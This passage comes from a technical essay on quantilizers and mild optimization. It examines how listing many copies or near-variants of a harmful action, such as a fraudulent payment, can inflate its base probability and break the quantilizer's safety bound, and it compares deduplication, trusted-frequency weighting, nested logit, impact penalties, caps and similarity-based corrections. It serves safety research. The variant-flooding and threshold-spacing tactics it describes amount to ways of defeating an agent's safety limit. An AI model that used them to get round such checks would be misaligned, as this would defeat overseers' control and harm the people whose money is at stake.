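Kim and colleagues also compare two definitions of equivalent steps. The broader one counts two steps as equivalent if they produce the same graph. The narrower one also requires them to be the same kind of step at symmetrical positions. The narrower definition misses some equivalent pairs, but Kim and colleagues proved that it is enough for correct sampling, because several parallel steps can share the probability of moving from one graph to the next. A designer who can fix the probability of each result therefore doesn't have to find every duplicate route to it. This works for graphs because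 a program can check whether two of them are the same under an exact definition, but nobody has such a definition for payments.

### The same behaviour or meaning

One can compare the behaviour of computer programs by running them. DeepMind's AlphaCode, which entered programming contests, did this. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), the system discarded about 99 percent of its candidate programs because they failed the examples in the problem statement. This could still leave thousands of programs, many of them trivial variants. A second model wrote new test inputs, and AlphaCode grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all of them. It could then avoid using its limited submissions on copies.

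Newer systems use the same method for other purposes. In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025), a system answers only if the largest group contains a large enough share of the programs, on the theory that a model that keeps writing equivalent programs is more likely to be right. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also groups programs by their outputs, including the types of error they produce, and then measures how far apart the groups are.

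Programs in the same group are known to behave alike only on the inputs tested. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike (*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, 2026). If two programs differ on 1 percent of inputs, 100 random tests have a 37 percent chance of missing the difference. If they differ on one input in a million, 1,000 random tests will miss it 99.9 percent of the time. A payment program that diverts money only for one unusual invoice number would almost certainly be grouped with one that never diverts money.

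An agent can't send real payments to see what happens, so it may have to compare what the orders mean. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, does this for answers to questions. The system asks a language model the same question several times and groups the answers that a second model judges to imply each other. "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go in the same group, but "The capital of France is Madrid" doesn't. If the answers spread over many groups, the first model is probably unsure.

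Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested this comparison step and found that it often treats answers that agree as different. Models that judge implication gave pairs of correct answers of very different lengths an average similarity of only 0.29 out of 1. A common alternative, which turns each answer into a list of numbers (an embedding) and compares the lists, made the opposite error. It gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which one answer was correct and the other had the key fact changed. Comparing embeddings could therefore easily treat payments to accounts 4417 and 4471 as the same.

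Hoche and colleagues then trained a comparison model on pairs of answers, treating two correct answers to a question as matching and a correct and an incorrect answer as different. Using this model raised semantic entropy's score for detecting wrong answers from 0.610 to 0.726, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison worked slightly better when the model could also see the question. Context should matter for actions too, since two payments may be the same for someone checking the company's balance but different for someone checking who received the money.

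The same method can also make opposite errors on different material. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, tried the implication test on programs and found that it put most of them into a single group, even when they did different things. They replaced it with a language model that judges whether two programs would give the same outputs for all valid inputs. When they checked these judgements by running the programs, 93 to 97 percent of the matches were correct, so about 3 to 7 in every 100 joined programs that behaved differently. In 11 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the new methods were the best at predicting which programs worked.

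### The same description by a person

A designer could instead ask people to describe each action, then merge the actions that get the same description. This uses people's sense of which differences matter, including differences that nobody has written into the proxy utility. For example, someone who knows the supplier's account number would call one order "paying the supplier" and the other "paying a stranger".

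People describe things at different levels of detail, though. A clerk who hasn't checked the account might describe both orders as "settling the March invoice". *ARIA* (2025), which trains agents to bargain, shows how much a broad description can cover. It sorted the moves from 1,000 bargaining games into 16 groups, then combined these into larger ones. The top level had only two groups, offers and decisions, and the offers included both fair and self-serving strategies.

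Language models can decide which actions are the same when there are too many for people to read. *SAG-Agent* (2025), a system that plays strategy games, prompts a language model to merge actions only if their names and descriptions are nearly identical in meaning or function. This is reasonable when the descriptions can be trusted. If the program that proposes actions also writes the descriptions, it can describe each of a thousand versions of one payment differently, or describe a fraudulent payment as an ordinary one.

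Human judgement isn't perfectly consistent either, but automatic methods can be compared with it. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared a general language model, a specialized implication model and embeddings with a human rater on answers to questions. The methods scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on several measures of agreement, where 1 is a perfect match, and none was best on every measure.

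### Why the same score is not enough

Matching proxy utilities is the easiest test in the table to run, because the agent already computes a score for each action, but it is also the least safe. Paying the supplier and paying the fraudster each settle one invoice, so they have the same score. The score leaves out the $9,000 loss, which is a hidden cost, so grouping by score treats the two payments as the same action.

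Other tests can have the same gap. Designers who forgot to include the recipient in the proxy utility may also have left it out of the state they use to compare effects. One might object that no test can solve this, since designers who knew all the differences that mattered could have included them in the proxy utility.

The objection is too strong, because it takes less knowledge to notice a difference than to judge it. A program can detect that the money goes to another account without knowing that this account belongs to a criminal. A detailed test of effects can therefore treat the two payments as different even if the designers never thought about fraud. But such a test will also treat two orders sent a minute apart as different unless the designers specify that the delay doesn't matter, so they still have to know which differences are harmless.

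### What the two kinds of error cost

A test that is too fine puts versions of the same action in separate groups. Suppose there are 99 harmless actions and 1,000 versions of a harmful one, which has the highest score, and the designer gives each group the same total probability. A perfect test produces 100 groups, one of them harmful, so a quantilizer with q = 10 percent does harm 10 percent of the time. Now suppose the test fails to match ten of the 1,000 versions, and each forms its own group. Eleven of the 110 groups are then harmful, and they make up the entire top 10 percent, so harm is certain, as it was with eleven copies on the earlier list.

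A test that catches 99 percent of versions gives little protection against someone who can generate them freely, because they only need to produce more. They could also keep only the versions that the test misses.

A test that is too coarse can do just as much damage, because merging harmless actions can have the same effect as splitting the harmful one. Suppose the test recognizes all versions of the harmful action as the same but lumps the 99 harmless actions into nine groups. The harmful group is now one of ten, so it fills the whole top tenth.

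A coarse test is also dangerous because it can group harmful actions with harmless ones. Suppose trusted clerks pay the real supplier 30 percent of the time and the fraudster 0.1 percent of the time, and the test merges the two payments. If the agent keeps these proportions within the group, nothing changes. But if it splits the group's probability evenly between them, the base probability of paying the fraudster rises to about 15 percent, and the average hidden cost under γ rises from $9 to about $1,355. At q = 10 percent, Taylor's limit on the quantilizer's average hidden cost is ten times as large, so it rises from $90 to about $13,500. The company could lose only $9,000, so the limit no longer guarantees anything.

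Adjusting the test usually reduces one error but increases the other. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) groups nearby taps on a phone screen into one decision. The distance it allows between taps helps determine how broad the groups are. If the distance is too small, two taps on the same button count as different decisions. If it is too large, a tap on "Pay" may count as the same decision as a tap on "Cancel" next to it.

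Average quality is a poor guide to whether the setting is right, since one bad group may be enough to cause harm. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), which groups answers by meaning, rejects a whole grouping if any one group is too loose. This guards against merging answers with different meanings, but not against splitting answers that mean the same thing.

A broad test is safer when designers only want to estimate γ(H) and don't merge anything, because it errs toward overestimating the risk. Suppose they can't tell which past payments were fraudulent, so they count every payment to a recently changed account, which comes to 0.4 percent of the records. If only 0.1 percent were fraudulent, they will expect a quantilizer with q = 10 percent to commit fraud up to 4 percent of the time, when the true limit is 1 percent.

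### Indifference and the division of possibilities

Philosophers know this problem from the principle of indifference, which holds that someone with no reason to favour any possibility should treat them all as equally likely. Suppose all we know is that the money will go to either the supplier or the fraudster, so each has a probability of one half. If we then learn that the fraudster has two accounts and list three possible destinations, the fraudster's probability rises to two thirds. This is called partition dependence, because the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. A base distribution that gives every entry on a list the same weight applies the principle of indifference to that list, so splitting a harmful action into more entries raises its total probability.

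One answer is the representation invariance principle, which the statistician Peter Walley proposed in 1996. It says that the probability of an event should not depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 payments, none of them fraudulent. A method that goes back to Laplace adds one imaginary observation to each category. With two categories, fraud and everything else, the probability of fraud is 1/1,002, or about 0.1 percent. If we divide fraud into ten versions, it gets ten imaginary observations and its probability rises to 10/1,011, or about 1 percent.

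Walley instead fixes the total number of imaginary observations, s, and considers every way of sharing them among the categories. The result is a range. An event that has happened n times in N observations has a probability between

n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s).

With s = 2, the probability of fraud is between zero and about 0.2 percent, however many versions of it we list. If the upper limit is right, a quantilizer with q = 10 percent would commit fraud at most 2 percent of the time.

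This answer has drawbacks. With no records, the range runs from 0 to 100 percent, which is no use to a designer. The designer must also choose s by judgement, and using 1 instead of 2 halves the upper limit in this example. A quantilizer needs a single distribution rather than a range, and the upper limits cannot serve as one. A hundred different actions that nobody has taken would each have an upper limit of 0.2 percent, or 20 percent in total, but the upper limit for all of them together is still 0.2 percent.

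One can also question the principle, because the number of possibilities is sometimes informative. Someone who learns that a die has 20 faces instead of six should think it less likely to land on a one. Walley's method also still needs a test for which past cases count as the same kind of action. If three of the 1,000 payments were frauds that nobody noticed, the upper limit should have been 0.5 percent.

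William MacAskill faced the same problem when asking how people should act if they are unsure which moral theory is right. He treats each theory as a voter, weighted by how likely it seems to be true, and combines the theories' rankings with Borda's rule. This rule is vulnerable to clones, but MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that the usual clone-proof alternatives, such as ranked pairs and Schulze's method, have a worse fault. Under those rules, becoming more confident in a theory can lead to a choice that is worse according to that theory.

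In the interview *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty* (Muehlhauser, 2014), MacAskill explains how to repair Borda's rule with a measure, which gives each option a size. "Drinking tea tomorrow" covers more possibilities than "drinking tea with my left hand tomorrow at 3pm", so it has a larger measure. An option's score is the total measure of the options that rank below it, instead of their number. Suppose A ranks above B and each has a measure of 0.5, so A's score is 0.5. If we split B into two versions with a measure of 0.25 each, A's score is still 0.5. Under the ordinary rule, it would have risen from 1 to 2. MacAskill credits the idea to Owen Cotton-Barratt.

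A mild optimizer could use a measure of this kind as its base distribution, since versions of an action would divide its size among them. The main objection is that there may be no natural way to choose the sizes. Suppose payments can range from $1 to $10,000. Payments above $1,000 make up 90 percent of the possibilities if every dollar counts equally, but 25 percent if every tenfold increase does.

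The sizes may also depend on facts that have nothing to do with the decision. If account numbers have ten digits and each number counts equally, almost all possible payments go to the wrong account. If the payment software offers a menu of 20 saved recipients, 95 percent of the possible payments do. The supplier has the same claim to the money in both cases. Basing the sizes on records of what trusted clerks do avoids this problem, because clerks rarely pay random accounts. But the sizes then reflect the clerks' behaviour rather than how many possibilities an option covers.

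## Setting the probability of a group of variants

A designer who can reliably tell which actions are versions of one another still has to decide how likely each group should be, and a bad choice can undo the benefit of grouping. For now, we assume that the versions in a group are exact clones.

The example agent is a quantilizer with q = 1 percent and 50 kinds of action. Forty-nine are harmless, and the harmful one has the highest proxy utility. Trusted people choose the harmful kind once in a million times. The table shows the results of the clone test for several ways of setting the base distribution γ.

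| Source of the probabilities | γ(H), one version | γ(H), 1,000 versions | Chance of harm, 1,000 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every version | 2% | 95% | 100% |
| One representative per group, all groups equal | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| Summed frequencies of trusted behaviour | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Description length, for a plan of 10 bits | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Impact penalty on every version | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 10% |
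| Equal weight for every version, with a 5% cap on each group's final probability | 2% | 95% | 5% |

Another option is to draw a group first and then one of its members. This method always passes the clone test, but its safety depends on how the designer sets the groups' probabilities.

### Removing duplicates discards evidence

The most obvious fix is to keep one variant from each group and sample evenly from those. With 50 groups, each has a base probability of 2 percent, and adding variants to a group cannot change that.

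But 2 percent is 20,000 times the rate at which trusted people choose the harmful kind. If γ matched their behaviour, the quantilizer would choose it at most once in 10,000 times (one in a million divided by 1 percent). With the duplicates removed, the harmful kind more than fills the top 1 percent, so the quantilizer is certain to choose it. Whenever q is smaller than one divided by the number of groups, a quantilizer that samples evenly over groups always chooses the top-ranked group, as a maximizer would. Reducing the chance of harm to one in 10,000 would require a million groups.

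Matching decisions by separate clerks are good evidence that an action is acceptable, but copies of the action listed by a program are no evidence of this. The rarity of fraud in the clerks' records is also evidence that people reject it.

### Adding up what trusted people do

Summing the frequencies of a group's versions keeps this evidence. As with the traders' ballots, the base probability of a group C is its share of trusted decisions, and that share is split among its versions.

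A quantilizer then chooses the group with probability at most γ(C)/q, however anyone subdivides it. If its versions are a₁, …, a_k, adding up the earlier bound for single actions, which Carey states as a lemma, gives

Q(C) = Σ Q(aᵢ) ≤ Σ γ(aᵢ)/q = γ(C)/q.

The right-hand side doesn't include the number of versions or their scores. The limit stays the same even if someone splits C into a million versions, changes how the versions share the total, or splits other groups at the same time.

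But the versions must share a fixed total probability. If each new version added its own one-in-a-million probability, about 10,000 versions would remove the protection entirely.

In practice, designers have to estimate γ(C) from a limited number of records. An action that people take once in a million times will usually be missing from a set of 1,000 records, so its estimated probability will be zero. About one such set in a thousand will include the action, and its estimated probability will then be 0.1 percent, so the quantilizer will take it up to 10 percent of the time. Averaged over all possible sets, the limit is still one in 10,000, but a designer has only one set, and it may be one that includes the action.

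Smoothing the estimates makes this worse. With 50 groups and 1,000 records, Laplace's method gives every unseen group a probability of 1/1,050. That is about 950 times too high for the harmful group, and the quantilizer would choose it up to 9.5 percent of the time.

Walley's principle that the way we divide the possibilities should not matter is also hard for a single estimate to satisfy. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that requiring this for every possible regrouping makes predictions far too confident. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) explains why this happens with the most common family of methods, which add the same number of imaginary observations to every category. Merging two categories adds their imaginary observations together, so the merged category has twice as many as the method would give a single category, unless that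 number is zero. With zero, someone who has seen only black ravens must be certain that the next raven will be black.

This overconfidence is partly useful for a quantilizer, because the agent only does things that a trusted person has done. But it also rules out good actions that nobody happened to take while the developer was collecting records.

### When versions have different scores

Subdividing an action does not change the limit γ(C)/q, but it can move the group's actual probability anywhere below that limit, because versions with different scores can fall on opposite sides of the quantilizer's cut-off. Splitting the action into clones leaves the probability unchanged, because they all have the same score.

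In another version of the trading example with q = 10 percent, 1 percent of trusted traders spread a false rumour about a company and 59 percent hold. The top 10 percent consists of market manipulation, the clever trade and part of the ordinary trade. The ordinary trade scores 10 and spreading a rumour scores only 5, so the agent never spreads rumours. Then a tenth of the rumour-spreading traders switch to a new version of the rumour that scores 40. This version has a base probability of 0.1 percent, all of it above the cut-off, so the agent now spreads rumours 1 percent of the time. If all the rumour-spreading traders switched, the agent would spread rumours 10 percent of the time, which is the limit.

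A designer therefore can't ignore a harmful kind of action just because it currently ranks low. It is safest to assume its probability could rise to γ(C)/q.

One could prevent part of a group from crossing the cut-off by giving the whole group a single score. The result depends on which score:

| Score used for the rumour group | Value | Chance of spreading a rumour |
|---|---|---|
| Separate score for each version | 5 and 40 | 1% |
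| Best member | 40 | 10% |
| Worst member | 5 | 0% |
| Plain average | 22.5 | 10% |
| Average weighted by base probability | 8.5 | 0% |

Scoring a group by its best member means one rare version can put the whole group over the cut-off. It also favors versions whose scores are overestimated. Suppose every version really scores 5, but the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of 1,000 estimates will typically be about 21, which is enough to outrank the clever trade.

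Picking a member of the group then raises a further problem. If the agent picks in proportion to base probability, it usually gets the version that scores 5, although it chose the group for the one that scores 40. If it always takes the best version, that version's probability rises from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, a hundredfold increase, while Taylor's bound allows only a tenfold one. The group as a whole is still within its limit, but if the best-scoring version is also the most harmful, the guarantee on the average hidden cost no longer holds.

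Scoring a group by its worst member lets someone sabotage good groups. Adding one money-losing version to each of the two honest kinds of trade would push both below holding in the ranking. The top 10 percent would then consist of manipulation, rumours and part of holding, and the agent would spread rumours 10 percent of the time. A group's lowest proxy utility is also a poor guide to harm, since harmful actions often score well.

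A plain average changes whenever someone lists another version, even one that nobody uses. The average weighted by base probability is the hardest to manipulate, because a version that trusted people never choose has no weight. But it is less useful when a few versions of an ordinary trade are excellent and the rest are mediocre, because the average hides the excellent ones.

### Being selective only within groups

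An agent can avoid multiplying a group's probability at all by first drawing a kind of action as often as trusted people choose it, then quantilizing among the versions of that kind. In the 50-group example, it would choose the harmful kind once in a million times instead of once in 10,000. Each version is at most 1/q times as likely as under γ, so the usual bound on hidden cost still holds.

The drawback is that the agent cannot learn to prefer better kinds of action. In the original trading example, it would manipulate the market 1 percent of the time but also hold 60 percent of the time. It could improve on the traders only by finding better versions of what they already do. The method suits tasks in which the kind of action is mostly settled and the details matter, such as writing a reply to a customer.

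### Nested logit

Choice theorists have developed other ways of choosing between groups and then within them. The nested logit model, which Pitis recommends for similar actions, uses a softmax policy at both stages. Within a group N, the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β_N u(a)). It picks the group itself with probability proportional to exp(μV_N), where

V_N = (1/β_N) ln Σ exp(β_N u(a)).

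The sum runs over the actions in the group, and V_N is the group's score. The number μ sets how strongly the agent favours high-scoring groups, and β_N does the same for actions within a group. When the two are equal, the model reduces to an ordinary softmax policy.

With k clones that each score u, the formula gives V_N = u + ln(k)/β_N, so the group's weight is

k^(μ/β_N) × exp(μu).

Nested logit therefore weakens the effect of clones without removing it. In Pitis's example, the ten paraphrases' share falls from 91 percent to 76 percent if μ is half of β_N, and to 56 percent if μ is a tenth of β_N. The share approaches 50 percent only as β_N becomes very large compared with μ.

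A small change fixes this. Replace the sum with an average, in which each member has a share p(a|N) and the shares add up to 1:

V_N = (1/β_N) ln Σ p(a|N) exp(β_N u(a)).

Clones now divide one share among themselves, and the group's score stays at u. The designer can then multiply the group's weight by its trusted frequency, γ(N). In the new formula, V_N approaches the weighted average of the members' scores as β_N approaches zero, and the best member's score as β_N grows. For the two versions of the rumour, the weighted average is 8.5, the best score is 40, and V_N is about 12.8 when β_N is 0.05.

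Pitis knows of no one who has worked out how to use nested logit when training language models on human feedback. Nested logit, like any softmax policy, also lacks the quantilizer's 1/q cap.

### The attribute rule

Nested logit needs someone to define the groups in advance. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, proposed a rule whose groups come from people's choices. It describes each option as a bundle of attributes. The decision maker first picks an attribute, then picks an option that has it. The probability of choosing option s from a set A is

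ρ_s(A) = Σₓ [wₓ / w(A)] × [ηₓ(s) / ηₓ(A)].

Here wₓ is the value of attribute x, and w(A) is the total value of all attributes found in A. The intensity ηₓ(s) measures how strongly option s has attribute x, and ηₓ(A) is the total intensity of x across all options in A.

Suppose 1,000 versions of market manipulation have a single attribute, "manipulates the market", which no other action has. Adding more versions doesn't change the first factor, because the attribute was already present. It only divides the second factor among more versions, so their total probability stays the same.

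Adding copies of an option can still raise their combined probability when options share attributes. In one of Gul and colleagues' examples, one airline flies to two destinations and another flies only to the first. A traveller who values the destinations equally and doesn't care about the airline picks the two-destination airline 75 percent of the time, because it gets all of the trips to the second destination and half of the trips to the first. If an identical two-destination airline is added, the pair's share rises to 83 percent, because together they get two thirds of the trips to the first destination. As more copies are added, their combined share approaches 100 percent.

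Gul and colleagues' axiom about duplicates allows this, because it protects only options that share no attributes with the duplicated one. If a harmful trade and a harmless trade both have the attribute "makes money", copies of the harmful trade can take nearly all of that attribute's probability. A designer could prevent this by allowing each kind of action only attributes that no other kind has, but the rule would then amount to drawing a group first and then a member of it.

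The rule's main attraction is that a designer can infer the attributes from observed choices. Gul and colleagues proved that, given enough variety in the options, only attribute rules satisfy both their axiom about duplicates and a weaker form of IIA that applies to options with nothing in common. The choice probabilities then determine the attributes and their relative values. In principle, a designer could use trusted people's choices to work out which actions they treat as the same, without writing a test for sameness.

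This would take far more data than ordinary behaviour provides. "Enough variety" requires, among other things, that each attribute have several options with that attribute and no other, and the designer has to see how choices change as the menu changes. Gul and colleagues call this setting idealized. Records of clerks paying bills would rarely come near meeting these requirements.

The effect of adding or removing copies of an action is harder to predict when choices come in several steps. Suppose someone who values s and t equally can take either one now or wait. If they wait, they get the same three choices again, and if they wait a second time, they must take s or t. They end up with s half the time. Removing s from the last step raises this to 54 percent, because waiting is now less likely to lead to s and the person is more likely to take s earlier. If s is the harmful action, removing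 its last copy therefore makes harm more likely.

### Rational inattention

In some cases an agent can work out for itself that copies deserve only one share. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, study a decision maker who is unsure what each action is worth and has to pay for information. They measure the cost by the average fall in entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions the decision maker has to ask. The best strategy picks action i with probability

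Pᵢ(v) = Pᵢ⁰ exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ Pⱼ⁰ exp(vⱼ/λ),

where vᵢ is the action's true value and λ is the price of information. This is the softmax policy weighted by a base distribution, with β equal to 1/λ. The prior weight Pᵢ⁰ takes the place of γ(a). It is the action's overall chance of being chosen before the decision maker has learned anything about the current situation.

The difference is that nobody supplies the weights. The decision maker sets them to maximize the average, over everything that might be true, of

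λ ln Σᵢ Pᵢ⁰ exp(vᵢ/λ).

If two actions always have the same value, their terms in this sum have the same exponential factor, so only their total weight matters. Adding a duplicate therefore gives the decision maker no reason to change that total. The duplicates split the original action's prior weight, in any proportion, and the other actions are as likely as before. When two actions are only similar, their combined probability falls as their values become more closely matched.

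Rational inattention would remove the advantage of having 1,000 copies, but it has a serious flaw as a safety measure. Its weights reflect what the agent expects to be valuable, not what trusted people do. If the harmful action has a higher proxy utility than every other action in all circumstances, the agent gives it all the weight and chooses it every time, however heavily it is penalized for gathering information.

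Two actions also count as duplicates here if their values always match. A bill-paying agent would therefore treat paying the supplier and paying the fraudster as duplicates, and it could give all their shared weight to paying the fraudster.

Adding an unrelated action can also cause problems, because it can make an existing action more likely. Suppose a safe action is always worth 0.5, and a gamble is worth 0 in a likely situation and 1 in an unlikely one. If the first situation is likely enough, it isn't worth the effort for the agent to find out which one it is in, so it always plays safe. Now add a third action that wins a great deal in the likely situation and loses as much in the unlikely one. Finding out the situation is now worth the effort, and an agent that learns it is in the unlikely one may well take the gamble.

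The result about duplicates also assumes that the agent knows which actions are duplicates before it starts gathering information. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, models a decision maker who is also unsure what characteristics each option has. When options are hard to identify, choices shift toward the most common characteristics, so having many copies could again be an advantage.

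The formula also depends on how the cost of information is defined. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, showed that a broader class of information costs can produce many other standard models of choice, including nested logit. Matějka and McKay acknowledge that their results depend crucially on the cost they chose, so a designer who used a different one would have to repeat the clone test.

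### Weighting by description length

Without records of trusted behaviour, a designer might give shorter plans more probability. Suppose each plan has a codeword, which is a string of bits, and no codeword is the beginning of another (a prefix-free code). A plan whose codeword has ℓ bits gets a probability of 2^(−ℓ), the chance that ℓ fair coin flips would spell out that codeword.

Padding a codeword then conserves probability. If someone splits a plan into two versions by adding a 0 or a 1 to its codeword, each version has probability 2^(−ℓ−1), and together they have 2^(−ℓ) as before. More generally, suppose version i needs mᵢ extra bits. The extra bits must themselves form a prefix-free code, and for any such code the terms 2^(−mᵢ) add up to at most 1, a fact known as Kraft's inequality. The versions' total is therefore

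Σ 2^(−ℓ−mᵢ) = 2^(−ℓ) Σ 2^(−mᵢ) ≤ 2^(−ℓ).

The group's total probability is capped at the original action's only if the new codewords extend the old one. If the designer instead gives each of eleven variants an unused 10-bit codeword, their total probability is 1.07 percent. A quantilizer with q = 1 percent would then be certain to choose one of them if they ranked highest.

One way to stop people choosing convenient codewords is to use Kolmogorov complexity, K(a), the length of the shortest program that outputs a. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* proves that if a simple program can tell which group each item belongs to, the weights 2^(−K) of a group's items sum to the weight of the group's own description, within a constant factor.

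The constant factor is a problem for anyone who needs a numerical guarantee. In the proof, a constant of 100 counts as reasonable. But a constant of 100 bits can multiply a probability by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and even 7 bits can multiply it by 128, which more than cancels a hundredfold safety margin. Also, no program can compute K exactly for every plan.

Another, more basic objection is that a quantilizer with this base distribution and q = 2^(−n) does roughly what an optimizer would do if it could use only plans of about n bits. Let a be the best plan that takes at most n bits to describe. Its base probability is at least 2^(−n), so the top fraction, from which the quantilizer samples, contains only plans that score at least as well as a.

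The comparison also works in the other direction. In a fixed pseudo-random list of plans drawn from the base distribution, the first 5 × 2ⁿ plans have a better than 99 percent chance of including at least one from the top 2^(−n). Describing that plan by its position on the list takes only a few more than n bits, plus a fixed number for the program that generates the list. An optimizer limited to slightly longer plans can therefore find one that the quantilizer might have chosen. If optimizing over short plans is dangerous, there is equal reason to worry about this quantilizer.

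How much the objection matters depends on q. At q = 1 percent, n is less than 7, so the fixed number of extra bits may matter more than n does. At q = one in a million, n is about 20.

The first half of the argument relies on short plans being likely, which may not be true when γ comes from trusted behaviour. A harmful plan can be easy to describe even if people almost never do it. If the one-in-a-million action takes 10 bits to describe, weighting by description length makes it about 1,000 times as likely as it is among trusted people. Like removing duplicates, this weighting discards the evidence that the action is rare.

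### Weighting by impact and capping groups

Another option that doesn't need a model of people is to make actions less likely the more they change the world. A designer could give each action a weight of exp(−κI(a)), where I(a) measures its impact and κ sets the strength of the penalty. I(a) might measure how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals.

An impact penalty fails the clone test if every version has its own weight. In the 50-group example, suppose the harmless kinds have no measured impact. A penalty κI(a) of about 9.9 then reduces the harmful action's probability to one in a million. But each copy adds the same weight again, so about 10,100 copies fill the top 1 percent. Assigning one weight to the whole group, shared among its versions, solves this problem.

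The result then depends on how good the impact measure is. Paying $9,000 to a fraudster barely changes what a bill-paying agent can do later, so this payment would probably get nearly the same weight as paying the supplier, even though the clerks in the earlier example pay the supplier 300 times as often. It is safer to start from trusted frequencies and use impact only to reduce them. As with missing candidates, the agent should assign the probability this frees up to doing nothing instead of rescaling the rest.

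A cap on each group's final probability limits the damage whatever the base distribution is. But copies can still raise the probability of a group that is below the cap. If a harmful group starts at one in 10,000 and each copy adds another one in 10,000, 500 copies bring it up to a cap of 5 percent.

If every group has the same cap, that cap also cannot be very low. With 50 groups, any cap below 2 percent leaves some probability unassigned, and a cap of one in 10,000 would let the agent act only 0.5 percent of the time. A cap of 5 percent would let it act every time. But to do as well as the cap allows, the agent would spread its choice evenly over the 20 best groups, as a quantilizer with q = 40 percent would if all 50 groups were equally likely. Harm would then happen 5 percent of the time.

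Caps work better when they differ between groups. A designer with records of trusted behaviour could cap each group at γ(C)/q and check the agent's final probabilities against these caps before it acts. The harmful group would be limited to one in 10,000, while a group that people choose from at least 1 percent of the time would have no effective limit at q = 1 percent. The caps would hold even if another program had filled the candidate list with copies, as long as any probability above them is assigned to doing nothing.

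## Handling variants that are similar but not identical

Most variants of an action differ at least slightly. A payment of $8,990 is almost the same as one of $9,000, and a payment of $8,000 is less similar. A designer can merge every pair of actions whose similarity meets a cut-off, or can let actions share probability according to how similar they are. Gradual sharing avoids some sudden failures of a cut-off. But an adversary can still gain by making the variants less similar to each other, and gradual sharing can make a harmful action more likely just because it is unusual.

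### Why a similarity threshold breaks down

Suppose a bill-paying agent can send money to unverified accounts. Clerks sometimes send $100 to a new account to check that it works, which is harmless, but sending $9,000 to a fraudster is harmful. The designer treats two payments as the same if their amounts differ by at most $100.

Now someone adds payments of $200, $300 and so on, up to $8,900. Each is within $100 of the next, so software that merges every matching pair puts all 90 payments in one group. The harmless test payment and the $9,000 fraud now count as the same action. This happens because similarity is not transitive. A can be similar to B, and B to C, without A being similar to C.

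The designer could require every pair in a group to be within $100 of each other. That stops the chain but makes the groups arbitrary. Payments of $8,950 and $9,080 are too far apart to share a group, and a payment of $9,000 could be grouped with either.

An adversary can also create variants that differ by slightly more than the threshold. Eleven payments that start at $9,000 and fall by $101 each time form eleven groups, and the smallest still takes $7,990. If there are also 99 harmless groups and all groups are equally likely, harm is certain at q = 10 percent, as it was with eleven exact copies on the earlier list. If the threshold is raised to $200, the adversary can space the payments $201 apart instead.

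*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) studies the same problem in news feeds, where one group can post thousands of rewordings of a single claim. It argues that no similarity threshold can reliably separate duplicates from independent posts, because AI-generated variants can have any degree of similarity.

### Dividing an option's weight by its crowd

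One gradual method measures how many options on the list are similar to each one, and how similar they are. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues developed it in *LESS is More* (2020) to help robots predict how people move. Such predictions usually come from a softmax policy, which has the same problem with routes as with buses. If four equally good routes lead to a goal, one going left and three nearly identical ones going right, the policy gives the left route a probability of only 25 percent.

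LESS, short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections", divides each option's weight by its total similarity to everything on the list:

p(a) ∝ exp(R(a)) / Σ_b s(a, b).

Here R(a) is the option's reward. After rescaling, the similarity s(a, b) is 1 for options with identical features and falls towards 0 along a bell curve as the features diverge. Bobu's group started from the attribute rule of Gul and colleagues and adapted it so that options with identical features share one option's probability. They then relaxed the requirement from identical features to similar ones.

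The test of this prediction used 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention check. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5 percent of people went left. A separate group saw three similar routes on the right, and 41 percent went left. For this second group, softmax had predicted 23 percent and LESS 47.5 percent. The result differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction. However, the second group had only 37 people, too few to detect a modest error.

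Predicting people well is a different matter from resisting an adversary. Suppose k variants of an action have similarity s to one another and none to anything else. Each has a crowd of 1 + (k − 1)s, so if their rewards are equal, together they count as

k / (1 + (k − 1)s)

options. As k grows, this approaches 1/s. The table applies the formula to the earlier list of 99 harmless actions and one top-scoring harmful one, using the crowd-adjusted weights as γ and setting q to 10 percent. It assumes that the harmless actions are all unlike one another.

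| Similarity between variants | Chance of harm, 11 variants | Chance of harm, unlimited variants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact copies) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 92% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Adding more near-copies barely helps an adversary, but making the variants less alike works well. When actions have many features, there are many ways to do this. A wider bell curve would help counter this tactic, but it would also make harmless actions share more of their weight. Bobu and colleagues set the width automatically from a sample of the options, so someone who controls the options could influence the width too.

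### The same correction in language models

In *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026) tried a crowd correction on small models that pick from a list of options in a single pass. Developers use such models for jobs like routing a customer's message to the right department.

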